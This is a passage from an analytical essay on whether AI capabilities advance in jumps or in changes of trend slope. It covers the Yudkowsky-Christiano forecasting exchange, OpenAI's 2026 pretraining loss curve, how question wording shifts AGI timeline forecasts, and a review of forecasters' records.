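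If intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, somebody might find it in a single step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented plenty of simple things, few of which caused jumps. This is a fair answer to an argument from simplicity alone, but it doesn't address Byrnes's specific reasons for thinking that early versions of the algorithm would look useless.

Copying would make an existing jump bigger, but couldn't create one. Software is easy to copy, so the first AGI could become a million AGIs within days. A new audio player can also be copied easily, but it causes no upheaval because its copies replace a slightly worse audio player that everyone already had.

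The argument from uneven skills has held up better. A machine that replaces a person has to be good enough at every part of the job, and by the time it is, it will be far better than the person at most parts. For example, when self-driving cars become safe enough to use, they may be much better than drivers at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts answers that people can use a partly finished technology long before it replaces them, as drivers already use computers to navigate. It admits that this doesn't work for every skill, because a computer's speed doesn't make a human driver any faster. AI's abilities have since proved extremely uneven. If a few weaknesses are keeping current models from doing whole jobs, fixing the last of them could cause a large jump in what the models can do.

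Payoffs may also have thresholds. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price, so bullet speed might jump without a jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern: they were vastly more powerful for their weight but not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power. On this reasoning, AI's usefulness per dollar is less likely to jump than its test scores.

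### Yudkowsky and Christiano look for a bet

In November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a long exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected AI to become overwhelmingly powerful with little warning, and Paul Christiano, who expected steep but continuous growth. They spent much of it looking for a disagreement about events that would happen before AI became that powerful.

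Christiano had already proposed a test in his 2018 essay, which the pair were discussing. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the usual rate, so on this view people would live through several very strange years before output doubled in one.

Yudkowsky didn't think economic output was a good measure. He argued that regulation might keep AI out of industries such as housing and medicine until it no longer needed anyone's permission, so economic statistics would show little before then. He also thought Christiano should be the one to make predictions, because Christiano's view was more specific. The lack of a four-year doubling in output so far doesn't favour either view. A four-year doubling driven by AI would count heavily against Yudkowsky,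 and a leap by AI from minor product to dominance would count against Christiano.

The one near-term disagreement Christiano and Yudkowsky found was over whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal score. If we treat the forecasts as exactly 8% and 16%, someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right should have made a modest shift, from 50% to about 67% for Yudkowsky. But Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%, and both systems failed to solve it, which is a point in his favor.

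AI companies' fast-growing revenue fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's, since Christiano expected weaker systems to do valuable work first. But both men expected progress that would surprise most people, so surprising progress alone is not evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

The best candidate for a recent break in an AI trend comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of how well its models do this. He wants developers to use the measure as a basis for shared safety limits.

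Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Give the model "I really like" and look up the probability $p$ that it gave to the token that actually came next, "chocolate". Do this for all $N$ tokens in a text, and the loss, also called log-perplexity, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

The typical probability that the model gave to the right token is then $e^{-L}$. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of Pachocki's figures, and the last column here follows from them:

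| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

The text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's code, which the company kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the factor is between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

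This is a change of slope, not a jump. Each new model is only somewhat better than the last, but progress stays at the faster rate, whereas after a jump it would return to its old rate from a better starting point. The two are easy to confuse. Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Someone who compared only the first and last models from those nine months would report a jump of over four years.

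The distinction matters most for predicting future progress. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the new rate and in almost three years at the old one.

The LessWrong user gw thinks the most likely explanation is a backlog, because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). Greg Brockman described Spud, the company's model of about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then also use computing power that it previously couldn't use well. On this account, the old slope was unusually flat and the new one is unusually steep. The loss fell by an average of 0.043 a year over the roughly three and a half years between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76, which is twice the old slope and just over a quarter of the new one.

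Anthropic's figures give this some support. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR's researchers see a 2026 speed-up in this curve too, but that it is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different texts, so their loss values are not comparable.

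Measurement could also explain part of the break. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and may not have corrected for the change. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage of 1,000 tokens is 900, or 0.90 per token. If a new method divides the same passage into 900 longer tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 1.00 per token and looks worse. Such a change, if uncorrected, would hide real progress before 2026. Toby Ord also suspects a measurement artefact. The post expresses doubt about this explanation, but adds that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

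The loss should soon start falling more slowly if the backlog explains most of the break, but it should keep falling at the new rate or faster if AI is now speeding up research on pretraining. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Another year of figures from both companies would make it much clearer which explanation is right.

### Breaks that do not line up

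The loss seems to be an incomplete measure of ability. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break in trend in 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Both indexes had begun rising faster earlier, while the loss was hardly moving. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from later stages of training and from reasoning.

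Kaplan makes the same point about reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise on tasks and learn from the results. Pretraining loss can't reflect any of its effects. METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long outputs to work on a problem, and that doing this better would improve test scores without changing the loss.

The earlier speed-up, which came with reasoning models in 2024, looks partly like a jump. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve on four measures, judging each curve by how well it predicted data not used to fit it. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of separate lines, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast. A single straight line did best on the fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside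 tools. In Grace's survey, too, 14 of the 15 trends with a sharp change in growth rate had at least one such change that coincided with a jump.

An industry-wide trend can also hide differences between companies. The blogger nostalgebraist (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024) separates the companies' records on Epoch's index. OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, so each company sped up once, and the pace at the frontier did not double twice. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore be the delayed effect of large-scale reasoning training, though many people credit AI coding assistants. dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) replotted Anthropic's results and found that they fit quite well with a jump at the company's Mythos models followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep. With so few models, it is hard to separate a jump from a change in slope.

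None of this shows where AGI would fall on any of the curves. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Yudkowsky's comment on OpenAI's graph: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Someone who had forecast the loss perfectly still wouldn't have known that a loss of 0.76 was enough for major mathematical discoveries. Pachocki's expectation for a loss of 0.70 has the same weakness.

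### How wording moves the date

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 2023, AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it called high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2047. For "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the median was 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues confirm both figures in their 2026 report for the RAND Corporation, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

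An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap of 69 years is hard to justify. Sarma and colleagues attribute it to the time AI would take to spread through the economy, but respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. A more likely explanation is that people think of surgeons and plumbers when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Sarma and colleagues also note that a change of framing can move the answers by ten to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

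The medians are also unstable. A year earlier, the medians for the same questions were 2060 and 2164. Nothing that happened in 2023 brought full automation 48 years closer, so these answers are better evidence of changing opinion than of when AGI will arrive.

The forecasting site Metaculus tries to avoid the problem by listing conditions that a judge can check. To count as "weakly general" AI in one of its questions, a single system must pass a form of the Turing test, score 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. Under a stricter question, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with expert judges, score highly on a broad exam and on programming problems, and use a robot to assemble a complicated model car from its instructions.

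Such conditions make a question possible to settle, but the date then depends on whichever condition is met last. If nobody teaches a leading model to build toy cars, the stricter question could stay open for years after AI had transformed most office work. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless report that forecasters' expected wait shrank from 50 years to about five as of 2025, even where the conditions include robotics.

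In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a panel about a target closer to real work, AI that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, said 2047. The experts gave a later date than those in the 2023 survey, even though that survey's target included physical work and was harder in most respects, so differences between panels can evidently affect forecasts more than three years of progress.

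### How the forecasters have done

Most forecasts about AGI can't be checked yet, but many forecasts about its components can. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in October 2026 and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and only the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that figure by July. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, but the best model reached 94% by September.

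Much of the error in Todd's own forecast comes from the shape of the scoring curve rather than from a missed jump. On the ability scale used earlier for saturated tests, 32% and 94% are 3.5 units apart. Models improving as fast as they did on FrontierMath's hardest tier would cover that distance in five to ten months. The revenue forecast was also wrong by months. Extending the trend from before the reasoning models would have produced errors of this kind, because the trend later became two to three times as steep.

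So most of the misses came from underestimating a fairly smooth trend, especially from not expecting it to steepen. The main exception is the arrival of reasoning models, which raised the level of ability as well as the rate of progress. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify, because ability can grow steadily for years before it produces an all-or-nothing result.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Naam compares the task lengths forecast in the scenario AI 2027 with the length of research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. The scenario's figures were 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. AI 2027 assumed that the trend would steepen much more than it has so far on real work.

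Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In November he shortened his forecast, largely because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the AI researcher Ege Erdil predicted slower progress. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

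Patel's update depends on other fields following mathematics, where answers are unusually easy to check. Steady gains in law or management would support Patel's dates even if no AI trend jumped.

The forecasting record is much less informative about whether anyone could predict a threshold. The questions resolved so far were about revenue and test scores, which have years of data, and people still misjudged them by months. Forecasters would have no such data on a reorganisation inside AI systems. The superforecasters' errors are a good reason to expect AI to pass the next benchmark early, but they are weak evidence about whether passing it will change anything else.
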